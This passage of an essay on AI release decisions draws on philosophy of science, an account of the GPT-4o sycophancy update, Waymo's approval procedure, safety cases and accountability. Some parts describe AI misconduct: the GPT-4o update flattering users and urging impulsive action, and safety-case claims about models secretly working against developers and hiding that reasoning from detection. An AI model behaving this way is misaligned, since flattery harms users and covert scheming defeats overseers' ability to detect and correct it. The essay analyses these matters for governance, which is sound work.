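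Like the Tennessee trial, the 400 hacking requests can show something narrow, in this case that a model rarely gives usable help with requests of that kind. To conclude that the model is safe to release, the company also needs to know how attackers work, what other tools they have, and how quickly defenders can repair software. Much of this evidence will support that conclusion without proving it. The company should still list its sources beforehand, so that it cannot pick the ones it likes afterwards. Cartwright's distinction is a strong argument against relying on one method, but not against fixing several in advance.

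### Three models, three criteria

According to Kuhn, there are too many acceptable ways to combine criteria. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) considers the more worrying possibility that there are none. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applies a theorem about voting proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in rankings of AI models. The table shows how three older models did on questions about formal logic. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for time and length.

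| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Suppose we compare three models on accuracy, length and time, and prefer whichever model in each pair wins on at least two of these criteria. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no overall ranking fits all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined.

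Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. In a comparison of 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped one place for speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place. This put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus overall, although neither model had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

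Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some such problem. He asked for a rule that produces a consistent overall ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- If every criterion puts A above B, the rule puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

If there are at least three options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking, and averaging ranks breaks the third condition.

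A company could give up the fourth condition and always put safety first, using other criteria only to break ties. Okasha discusses a similar proposal for science, in which scientists would always choose the theory that best fits the data. His main objection is that data contain random errors, so the theory with the closest fit is not always the best one. Safety scores contain random errors too. If one model fails on two of 400 requests and another on three, the difference could easily be due to chance, but under this rule it would outweigh any difference in usefulness.

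The philosopher Michael Morreau objected to the first condition. He argued that if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, no new observation could reverse that, so a rule does not have to work for rankings in which Ptolemy's is simpler. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this but replied that Arrow's problem can also arise with a smaller set of possible rankings. He thought it was still an open mathematical question whether it does so in this case.

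### The escape by comparable scores

Rankings discard most of the information in the table. GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5, while GPT-3.5's answers are about a sixth of a byte shorter. A majority vote counts these two advantages equally. The economist Amartya Sen showed that a rule can avoid Arrow's result if it uses scores as well as rankings and people can compare scores on one criterion with scores on another.

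Suppose someone decides that an extra byte is as bad as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy, and that an extra second is as bad as losing w points. A model's overall score is then

accuracy in points − w × seconds − 5 × bytes

The table gives the results for two values of w.

| Model | Score if w = 10 | Score if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54 | −39 |
| Qwen1.5 | 36 | −25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | −47 |

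Neither column contains a cycle, and adding a fourth model would not change the order of the first three. But GPT-4 comes first if speed gets little weight, and Qwen1.5 comes first if it gets a lot. Okasha concludes that the same is true in science, where comparable scores solve Arrow's problem but bring back Kuhn's, because many sets of weights are acceptable.

Statisticians sometimes have a good argument for a particular weight. The Akaike criterion scores a hypothesis by how well it fits the data (the logarithm of the probability it gives them) minus the number of adjustable quantities it contains. An extra quantity is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than one unit, and mathematical arguments support this weight. Nobody has a comparable argument for how many abandoned tasks should count as much as one unauthorised action. Jacob Stegenga, another of Okasha's critics, thinks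 such comparisons are rarely possible in science, and Okasha agrees that they sometimes cannot be made.

Measuring a single underlying ability might avoid the need for weights, but researchers disagree about whether there is one to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe this disagreement in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Some researchers see intelligence as a single capacity and combine scores from many fields, while others think it consists of separate abilities that nobody can rank on one scale. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works very well in a desert but would work badly in a forest. A company does not need to settle this before a release, because an overall measure of intelligence would not show how often the model exceeds its permissions.

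Arrow's theorem is also less of a problem for release decisions than it first seems. It applies only when there are at least three options, and a choice between releasing one model and holding it has two. Limited access adds a third, but the three options have a natural order, from no access to full access. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if each criterion ranks one option highest and the others lower the further they are from it in such an order. Usefulness probably favours full access, then limited access, then none, and preventing misuse favours the reverse. Equal treatment of customers could be an exception, since it might favour giving the model to everyone or to nobody over giving it to a few partners.

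A company that sets a separate pass mark for each test avoids the theorem more directly, because it does not combine rankings. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a similar way to avoid it for scientific theories, in which scientists grade theories in shared terms. "Pass" and "fail" are the simplest such grades. The company still has to decide how strict each pass mark should be, which again means deciding how much weight to give each test.

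### From choosing theories to releasing systems

Kuhn thought that science benefits when scientists apply the same criteria differently. Some astronomers had to accept Copernicus's system early for anyone to make Kepler's improvements, but if all of them had accepted it at once, they would have abandoned a working system for one that was no more accurate. Because astronomers disagreed, the profession could explore the new theory without depending on it.

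Among AI companies, the same variety can make a wrong release more likely. Suppose ten companies each have an equally dangerous model that they should hold back, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the public is then exposed to the danger even if the other nine judged correctly. Variety does help when some companies wrongly hold back a useful kind of system, because it will probably reach users if any of the ten releases it.

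Scientists can also risk mistakes because others have time to correct them. Chemists who defended the phlogiston theory of burning for too long did little harm, and other chemists replaced it with the oxygen theory. But a company cannot recall an AI model that people have downloaded, and any other model may harm someone before the company withdraws it.

Kuhn trusted the collective judgement of a whole community of trained scientists, many of whom have no stake in a particular theory. A release committee is a small group inside a company that stands to profit from the release, and most other experts cannot see its evidence. Trust in scientists' judgement about theories therefore does not by itself justify trusting a company's executives to decide when to release an AI system.

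Feyerabend's view of success fits a release decision worst of all. He compares scientists to architects whom we can judge only once their building is finished and either stands or falls. If a city believed this, it would have strong reason to inspect the plans before letting anyone inside, and to admit only a few people at first.

Feyerabend's arguments still apply to the search for dangers, where a strange idea does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. A tester should be free to try a method that colleagues consider absurd. Feyerabend would resist separating this search from the release decision, because he wanted to abolish the distinction between how scientists discover ideas and how they justify them. But people outside the company start to bear the risk on a definite date, when the system is released. The company can give its testers complete freedom before that date and still demand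 strict evidence for the release.

### Feyerabend on experts

Feyerabend's work supports rejecting fixed rules but not leaving decisions to experts, because he distrusted expert authority at least as much as he distrusted rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, his early work recommended using science to correct common knowledge, while his later work recommended protecting common knowledge from "the tyranny of scientism".

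Feyerabend developed the political side of his argument against a single method in *Science in a Free Society*, parts of which he included in later editions of *Against Method*. If no method guarantees success, he reasoned, scientists may know more details than other people, but they are no better at judging which projects will succeed. The public can therefore take part in decisions about science, and should when those decisions affect it. He wanted democratic control over scientific institutions and research programmes. He also thought that non-experts often know more than experts, and gave the example of aid workers who had learned to combine their training with local knowledge. He denied being a populist who thinks all knowledge comes from "the people".

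An AI release affects many people who have no part in the decision, so on Feyerabend's view they should have a say in it. His argument is an objection to a company's private committee as much as to a fixed test. It is still compatible with some fixed tests. Members of the public who cannot follow every technical argument might reasonably insist that a company write down its limits beforehand, so that they can see whether it kept to them. Feyerabend would probably want the public to be free to change those limits later.

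His claim that experts judge promises no better than others do is too strong for questions that specialists can check, such as whether an attack works. It is more plausible for decisions about how much risk to accept, because a specialist's training does not give their preferences more weight than those of the people at risk.

### What the arguments tell against

The table separates arguments against relying on one method from arguments against rules of any kind.

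| Argument | Tells against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cartwright | One method | A method that proves a narrow claim needs support from others before a company can draw a wider conclusion |
| Norton | One method for every system | The facts that justify an inference differ from one system to another |
| Feyerabend | Rules of any kind, if they allow no exceptions | Scientists have sometimes needed to break every rule |
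| Polanyi | Rules of any kind, if they leave out skilled assessors | Assessors cannot write down everything they know |
| Kuhn | Neither | People can reasonably choose different weights, so a company can choose some and keep to them |
| Okasha, using Arrow's theorem | Neither | Pass marks, comparable scores and two-way choices avoid the problem |

Kuhn's argument rules out the defence that science alone shows how a fixed test should weight its criteria. A company that uses such a test has to take responsibility for choosing the weights.

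The arguments of Cartwright and Norton apply almost unchanged to release decisions, because they concern what evidence can support, regardless of who uses it or why. Feyerabend's and Polanyi's arguments depend more on conditions that are common in science but rare in release decisions. Breaking a rule is a reasonable risk when failure does little harm and others can correct it, and unspoken skill deserves trust when the person has a record of being right. A company that wants to release a model after it has failed a test would need to show that its case meets these conditions.

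## What to do when tests and experts disagree

In April 2025 OpenAI had the opposite problem with an update to GPT-4o, which had passed its tests but which some expert testers doubted. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. It measured the update's maths, coding, conversation and personality with sets of prepared tasks, which it calls offline evaluations. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, along with answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage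 with those for the existing version.

The offline test results for OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please), and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the users' reaction and the testers' vague doubts, and it went with the users.

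The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said that the release was "the wrong call".

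Perhaps the experts should have prevailed, since they noticed something that every measurement had missed. OpenAI partly agrees, and writes that their assessments "were hinting at something important". Its account equally supports the lesson that a test was missing. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test before release tracked sycophancy. With such a test, OpenAI might have had a bad score to act on, rather than only the experts' impressions.

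The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it would probably have come out well whether or not the model had become sycophantic. In Mayo's terms, it was not a severe test. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the result by the same kind of rating, on which a model trained this way will tend to do well.

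OpenAI acted on both lessons. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it committed to blocking a release because of qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and report problems.

The second commitment doesn't specify how strong a doubt has to be to block a release, and a single failure isn't enough to decide that. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Testers' unease about this update was much stronger evidence of a problem if it was the only one that worried them than if most of them had.

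### What a warning is worth

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate models have a serious defect. The tests pass 40% of the defective models and 95% of the sound ones. Experts flag 50% of the defective models and 10% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for all 10,000 models.

| Tests | Experts | Defective models | Sound models | Share that are defective |
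|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No flag | 200 | 7,695 | 2.5% |
| Pass | Flag | 200 | 855 | 19% |
| Fail | No flag | 300 | 405 | 43% |
| Fail | Flag | 300 | 45 | 87% |

Before any testing, a model has a 10% chance of being defective. Passing the tests lowers this to 400/8,950, or about 4.5%. If the experts then flag the model, the chance rises to 200/1,055, or about 19%. The model is still probably sound, but the risk is about four times what it was after the pass.

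Now suppose the experts are more easily alarmed and flag 40% of sound models. A flag after a pass then raises the risk only to 200/3,620, or about 5.5%. The experts catch as many defective models as before, but a flag is much weaker evidence of a defect because they also flag so many sound models. A company can find out which kind of experts it has by asking them to record any concerns about every update, including those that turn out well.

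Whether 19% is too high depends on the stakes. By the earlier formula, p < B/(B + L), a flagged model is worth releasing only if the loss from a defective one would be less than about 4 times the gain from a sound one. For a model that passed without a flag, the limit is about 38 times. The flag changes the decision only if the loss is between about 4 and 38 times the gain. With the easily alarmed experts, this range narrows to 17 to 26 times.

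All of this assumes that the tests and the experts err independently, so that experts catch half of the defective models that passed the tests and half of those that failed. In practice, experts may miss the same defects as the tests. If they flagged only 100 of the 400 defective models that passed, a flag would raise the risk to about 10% instead of 19%. Experts may also catch more than half of the defective models that passed, since a company may use them to look for defects its tests don't cover. If they flagged 300 of the 400, the risk would rise to 26%. OpenAI thinks its testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements missed, which suggests that a vague warning about GPT-4o deserved more weight than it would if the errors were independent.

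Experts should write down their concerns before they see the test results. An expert who has already seen excellent scores may dismiss a doubt that would otherwise have seemed worth reporting.

### Rules for combining the two

The next table applies several rules to the same 10,000 models.

| Rule | Wrong releases | Wrong holds |
|---|---|---|
| One test decides alone | 400 | 450 |
| A model must pass three such tests | 64 | 1,284 |
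| Experts may hold a model that passed one test | 200 | 1,305 |
| Experts may only order an investigation of a model that passed | 240 | 621 |
| Experts always prevail over the test | 500 | 900 |

The simplest rule is for the company to choose the tests and pass marks beforehand and hold the model if it fails any test. This sharply reduces wrong releases, because a defective model has to get past every test, but it adds wrong holds, because a sound model has more chances to fail by accident. With ten independent tests that each wrongly fail 5% of sound models, 40% of sound models would fail at least one. The reduction in wrong releases also depends on the tests having different weaknesses. OpenAI could have required GPT-4o to pass ten tests of maths, coding and resistance to malicious users and still released a sycophantic model.

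A company can instead run the tests first, then let experts hold a model that passed but not release one that failed. In the illustration, this halves wrong releases but almost triples wrong holds. Similarly, OpenAI's commitment after GPT-4o allows qualitative signals to block a release but not to override a bad result.

But a company can hold a flagged model temporarily while it investigates. Suppose the investigation confirms 80% of real defects and clears 80% of sound models. Of the 1,055 models that passed the tests and were flagged, the company would then release 684 more sound ones and 40 more defective ones than if it held them all permanently. Permanent holds are still better if a wrong release does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrong hold. For an update to a chatbot's personality, which the company can withdraw, a few days of investigation would often be the better choice.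 OpenAI described its decision as whether to withhold the update because of the testers' doubts, but it could also have delayed the update long enough to find out what they had noticed.

A more flexible rule lets experts overrule the tests in either direction. The test result stands unless someone explains in writing what the test missed, with supporting evidence, and somebody else approves the override. Such overrides can correct or add both wrong releases and wrong holds. If the experts always overruled the test when they disagreed with it, there would be 500 wrong releases and 900 wrong holds, compared with 400 and 450 using the test alone.

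Written reasons for an override help only if someone rejects the bad ones. "We looked and found nothing wrong" should not be enough to release a model that failed, because in the illustration 43% of such models are defective. A plain fact like Meehl's broken leg is a much better reason. Even then, a company that finds a fault in its test can often fix the test and rerun it instead of overriding the result.

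A written record also lets the company check how its overrides turned out, although this takes a long time. If the company released ten models that had failed a test and none caused harm, the true rate of harm from such releases could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

A company should require reasons whenever someone overrules experts, as well as when someone overrules a test. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group when it recommends safeguards. In the case of GPT-4o, the people who set aside the testers' doubts were overruling expert advice, not a test, so a rule that required reasons only for overruling tests would not have applied to them.

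### Waymo's criteria and committees

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published a detailed procedure that combines stated criteria with a committee's judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a new version of its driving system. Waymo applies the same kind of analysis before it makes major software updates, introduces new vehicles or moves into new areas, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

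Some of the criteria are close to fixed tests. For example, Waymo tests the system in simulated conflicts that other road users cause, and compares the outcomes with those of a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score. The company also predicts the system's collision rate per million miles at each level of severity, and compares it with a human benchmark. Other criteria depend more on judgement, such as a qualitative analysis of how the system behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Several concern the company's own work, including whether staff have dealt with every known fault that could affect safety.

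The procedure runs as follows:

1. The specialist in charge of each method recommends a target.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the recommendations, and a Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins.
3. The specialists evaluate the new version and report the results.
4. The steering committee considers the reports together and recommends a decision.
5. The Safety Board makes the decision and sets the terms of the release.

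Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others, and that a single failing indicator seldom means the risk is unreasonable. However, a single event has sometimes blocked a whole deployment. Favarò and colleagues combine the results by judgement because they think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into a single figure. The committee can therefore avoid wrongly holding back a release when one measurement fails for a reason that hardly affects safety, but it can also wrongly approve a release by explaining away a failure that mattered.

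Waymo limits this danger partly through the terms of release. The board can exclude dense fog, introduce the new version gradually, or cap the fleet's mileage in each city. Suppose tests suggest one serious crash in ten million miles, but some experts think the true rate could be five times higher. Over 20 million miles, the expected number of serious crashes is between 2 and 10. With a cap of one million miles, it is between 0.1 and 0.5. The board can let the fleet gather evidence without first deciding who is right, because the cap limits the harm if the higher estimate is correct.

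AI companies can use the same approach for harms that grow with use, but it is harder to use for a harm that one user could cause. It also works only if monitoring can detect the problem. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release of the GPT-4o update, and it made the company more confident in the model.

To reduce confirmation bias, Waymo also has a team independent of the people who run the methods write its safety case. Another internal reviewer then checks it, but all of these people work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues, who also work there, left the numerical targets out of their paper because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Without the targets and results, an outsider can't tell how often the board has approved a version that missed a target. An AI company could copy the procedure and fix this weakness by publishing its targets and results. The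 human benchmark would be harder to copy, because people have driven enough miles to show how often they crash, but there is no comparable record for most of what a general AI model does.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Reviewers with a veto must find a reason to stop a release, whereas a safety case requires the developer to justify going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this requirement to developing a system as well as deploying it.

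The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for public release", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The developer responds to each defeater by providing better evidence, adding a safeguard, or narrowing the claim. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

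The claims that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to examine at OpenAI show how such an argument fits together. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four, all about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
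- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A reviewer who defeats the last claim also weakens the third. If OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind an attempt, then its failure to find any attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. A list of test scores would not show this connection, so a committee reading one might count the third claim as independent evidence.

A safety case can reduce wrong releases by exposing a gap between the tests and the conclusion. It can also prevent some wrong holds, because a developer can answer a failed test by showing that a safeguard deals with the failure. But it leads to more wrong releases if people accept poor evidence because the argument is persuasive, and to more wrong holds if reviewers keep raising new objections after the developer has answered the important ones well.

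On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. The same procedure could still be used for a release, with different claims.

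According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines say that someone from another team should look for holes in the case for a training run, assess the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should carry out a plan to pause all the affected runs.

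thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power is not concentrated at one level of management. More vetoes catch more defects but also stop more sound models. If three people each flag 10% of sound models independently, they will hold 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, between them. Three executives who share the same information and the same launch date will agree more often than that, which means fewer wrong holds but also less protection against a mistake they all make.

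OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, its former safety transparency lead, says that OpenAI and other developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than those industries. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that everything on the list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a serious problem for a release decision, because people may trust a document in the form used for nuclear power stations as much as they trust nuclear engineering, even if the work behind it is less rigorous.

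### When the argument is better than the evidence

The same problem can arise inside a company. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that an over-polished safety case can be coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts, which they call "pathological coherence". They worry about it more now because companies are in a hurry and AI tools can produce a coherent-looking document although nobody involved understands the system.

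Suppose a committee accepts the safety case for 95% of sound models and for 80% of defective ones, because the cases are so well written. If a tenth of models are defective, acceptance lowers the chance that a model is defective only from 10% to about 8.6%. The test in the earlier illustration lowered it to 4.5%, although it produced only a pass or a fail.

To find such weaknesses, Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the writers excluded inconvenient facts, whether the argument works only because they drew the system's boundary too narrowly, and whether they played down disagreements among experts. The last question applies to Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, because the report of a unanimous result concealed that five employees had first answered differently.

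They would also have the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand the case well enough to decide. To support this claim, the decision-maker shows that they can explain the argument, trace its reasoning, predict how it would change if some of the evidence were weaker, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. One proposed exercise is to defend the case without help from AI. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on a specialist for some parts, but have to explain why they trust that specialist.

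There is little evidence yet that this leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found the method workable, and using it led them to improve the safety case. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but had not yet given them to anyone. An executive could learn to pass such tests and still give too much weight to a launch date.

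Their proposal for "felt unease" is useful even without the rest of the method. A decision-maker who feels that something is wrong treats the feeling as a reason to search for a flaw. If they still feel uneasy after the search, they record a formal objection that the safety case must address. If the unease goes away, they record why. OpenAI could have treated its testers' doubts about GPT-4o this way. Testers could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plans and angry messages, then asked people who did not know which version was which to mark the replies that encouraged the user. If the new version had encouraged users much more often, OpenAI would have had a specific reason to hold the update and a starting point for the test it lacked.

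## Who answers for a wrong release

A company can search hard for the flaw behind its testers' unease and still release a system that does serious harm. The people harmed will want to know who decided to release it and why, and whether anyone will be held accountable.

### What accountability requires

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For a release decision, the actor is the company or person that decided, and the forum could be a court, a regulator, the company's board or a journalist.

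The actor must have an obligation to explain what it did, so a company that voluntarily publishes a blog post is not giving an account. Publishing documents is not enough either, because there may be no particular person or body that examines them. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Feyerabend's argument for giving the public a say in AI releases is therefore an argument for participation, which a company could grant without answering to anyone afterwards.

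Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, even if the forum rarely imposes them. They can be informal, such as the bad publicity that damaged the career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. They can also come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a bad decision but usually needs parliament to act on it.

### One wrong release at two companies

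Suppose two companies each release a model that criminals use to break into the computers of 40 clinics, which then have to cancel operations. One company released its model because, in testing, the model gave usable help with only three of 400 hacking requests, within the limit of four. At the other, a committee of five read the test results and the testers' notes and judged the model safe enough. A regulator now wants an explanation from both companies.

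| | The company with the test | The company with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who can answer | The people who chose the requests, grading scheme and limit, and the staff who ran the test | The five members, and the staff who prepared their papers |
| What to ask them | Did you follow the procedure, and why did you think it suited this model? | What did you believe about the risk, and what would have changed your mind? |
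| Records to request | The requests, answers and grades, and proof of when the company set the limit | The committee's papers, and minutes if anyone took them |
| Signs of an error | A departure from the procedure, or a test that did not fit the model | A warning that nobody followed up, or a conclusion that the papers did not support |

Investigators can separate error from bad luck more easily at the company that used the test, because they can repeat it. Suppose they send the model 4,000 new requests of the same kind. If it gives usable help with 80, its failure rate is about 2%, twice the intended limit. A model with that rate passes the original test about one time in ten, so the company was unlucky, but it also chose a test that lets such models pass that often. If the model gives usable help with only 20, its failure rate is about 0.5%, so the test measured it well and the people who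 set the limit have to defend that limit. The criminals may also have used the model in a way that none of the requests resembled, in which case the company has to explain why it relied on those requests.

Investigators cannot test the decision by asking the committee to make it again, because its members now know about the clinics, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. But they could remove the names from the committee's papers, mix those papers with others from releases that went well, and give them all to ten other experts. If eight of the ten would also have released the model, the committee was probably unlucky. If only one would have, the committee's members would need to explain why they approved it. The investigators would also need to question the staff who prepared the papers, because the ten experts would repeat any mistake caused by a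 test result missing from them.

### Whether fixed tests improve accountability

One argument for fixed tests is that outsiders can see whether a company obeyed its own rule. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Since the score was over the limit, the only remaining dispute was whether the rule exempted coding models. If a committee had simply judged the model honest enough, outsiders could not have checked whether the company had followed its rule.

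Outsiders can check whether a company followed its release rule only if the company shows them the rule. In October 2025 METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test gpt-oss, its downloadable models. OpenAI did not share its risk thresholds, the reasons for them, or the procedure it had followed to preregister them, so METR counted its request for clear criteria as only partly met. A court can demand the document later, so a private threshold may still be useful if the company can prove when it set the threshold.

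Another argument for fixed tests is that a company cannot reinterpret the result afterwards, though it can still argue about what the rule covers, as xAI did.

A fixed test can also shift the blame to people whom nobody thinks to question. A manager who releases a model after it passes can truthfully say that she followed the procedure, and the people who wrote the test can truthfully say that they wrote it for an earlier model and never saw this one. If both are right, nobody at the company decided that this model was safe. The company can prevent this by requiring a named person to certify before each release that the test still suits the model, and by holding that person responsible for the judgement.

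Finally, people can use a test to avoid blame. An engineer might notice something strange about a model the night before its release, in an area the test doesn't cover. If she raises it and is wrong, she will have delayed the launch for nothing, but if she keeps quiet and the model does harm, she can point out that it passed the test. She can therefore protect herself by saying nothing, even if she thinks the release is probably a mistake. People can also use a test to avoid blame for wrongly holding a model back, and with less risk, because few outsiders ask about a model they have not used.

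### Why officials adopt rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter studied why officials choose to work by rules and numbers. He examined the American government engineers who developed cost-benefit analysis, in which a project goes ahead only if its benefits are worth more than its costs. At first the engineers had little faith in calculation. They had their own ideas about where to build dams and canals, and they settled their plans through political negotiation. As the number of projects grew from the 1930s, critics and competitors attacked their planning, and the engineers responded by claiming that their decisions were all a matter of calculation. Opponents held them to this claim in public hearings and in court, so the engineers had to turn their makeshift sums into a formal method.

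Porter concludes that officials adopt numbers because other people distrust their judgement. This distrust also explains why experts may accept a rule they know is incomplete. In a controversy, he writes, even admired experts may follow a simple rule to avoid accusations of manipulating the analysis. Porter (1996) later argued in *Culture of Objectivity* that private, unspoken knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods suit large audiences. Members of a release committee who have worked together for years may understand one another well, but they cannot expect strangers to trust their conclusion for that reason.

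AI companies adopted thresholds in much the same situation, and watchdogs have tried to hold them to their promises. But the engineers, whose opponents could take them to court, could not go back to their old methods, while Anthropic was able to drop its voluntary promise to pause. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, outsiders who see only the final conclusion that a system lacks a capability cannot tell whether the pressure affected it.

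Porter also warns that officials can change a number without changing what it is supposed to measure. A government can lower its count of Covid cases by testing fewer people. An AI company can similarly lower a model's scores on capability tests by putting less effort into elicitation.

### How to make a judgement answerable

Courts regularly examine professional judgement. A surgeon who operates on a patient who then dies may have to explain the decision in court, where other surgeons testify about whether a competent colleague could have made it. This works because the surgeon can be identified, the hospital has notes, and other people know the job. Some people think a release committee that relies on expert judgement would escape accountability altogether, because nobody can show that it broke a rule if no rule tells it what to decide, and its members can think of good reasons after the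 event. But a committee can also name its members, keep notes, and have its decisions examined by others who know the work.

A developer can begin by naming one person to make the release decision. Others can advise, but that person has to explain the outcome and cannot say that the committee decided. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with new AI laws, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union. This identifies which company to sue, but not which person to question about a particular release.

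The decision-maker should also record their reasons and predictions before the release. In the framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could change that. This is a good idea, because a company that writes "we rely on the fact that no user has got past this safeguard" gives a regulator something to check. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments but does not clearly promise to publish the justification.

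Numerical predictions help a forum judge a decision-maker over several releases. Suppose the decision-maker gives each of ten independent releases a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If that estimate is right, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will cause serious harm, so one harmful release is weak evidence that they misjudged the risk. The chance of three or more is only about 1%, so if that happens, they have almost certainly been underestimating the risk. Without the recorded 5%, they could say afterwards that they had always known these releases were risky.

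Anyone who disagrees should also be able to record their objection, and the decision-maker should reply in writing. A regulator could then see which objections the company had heard, instead of relying on people's memories after a disaster.

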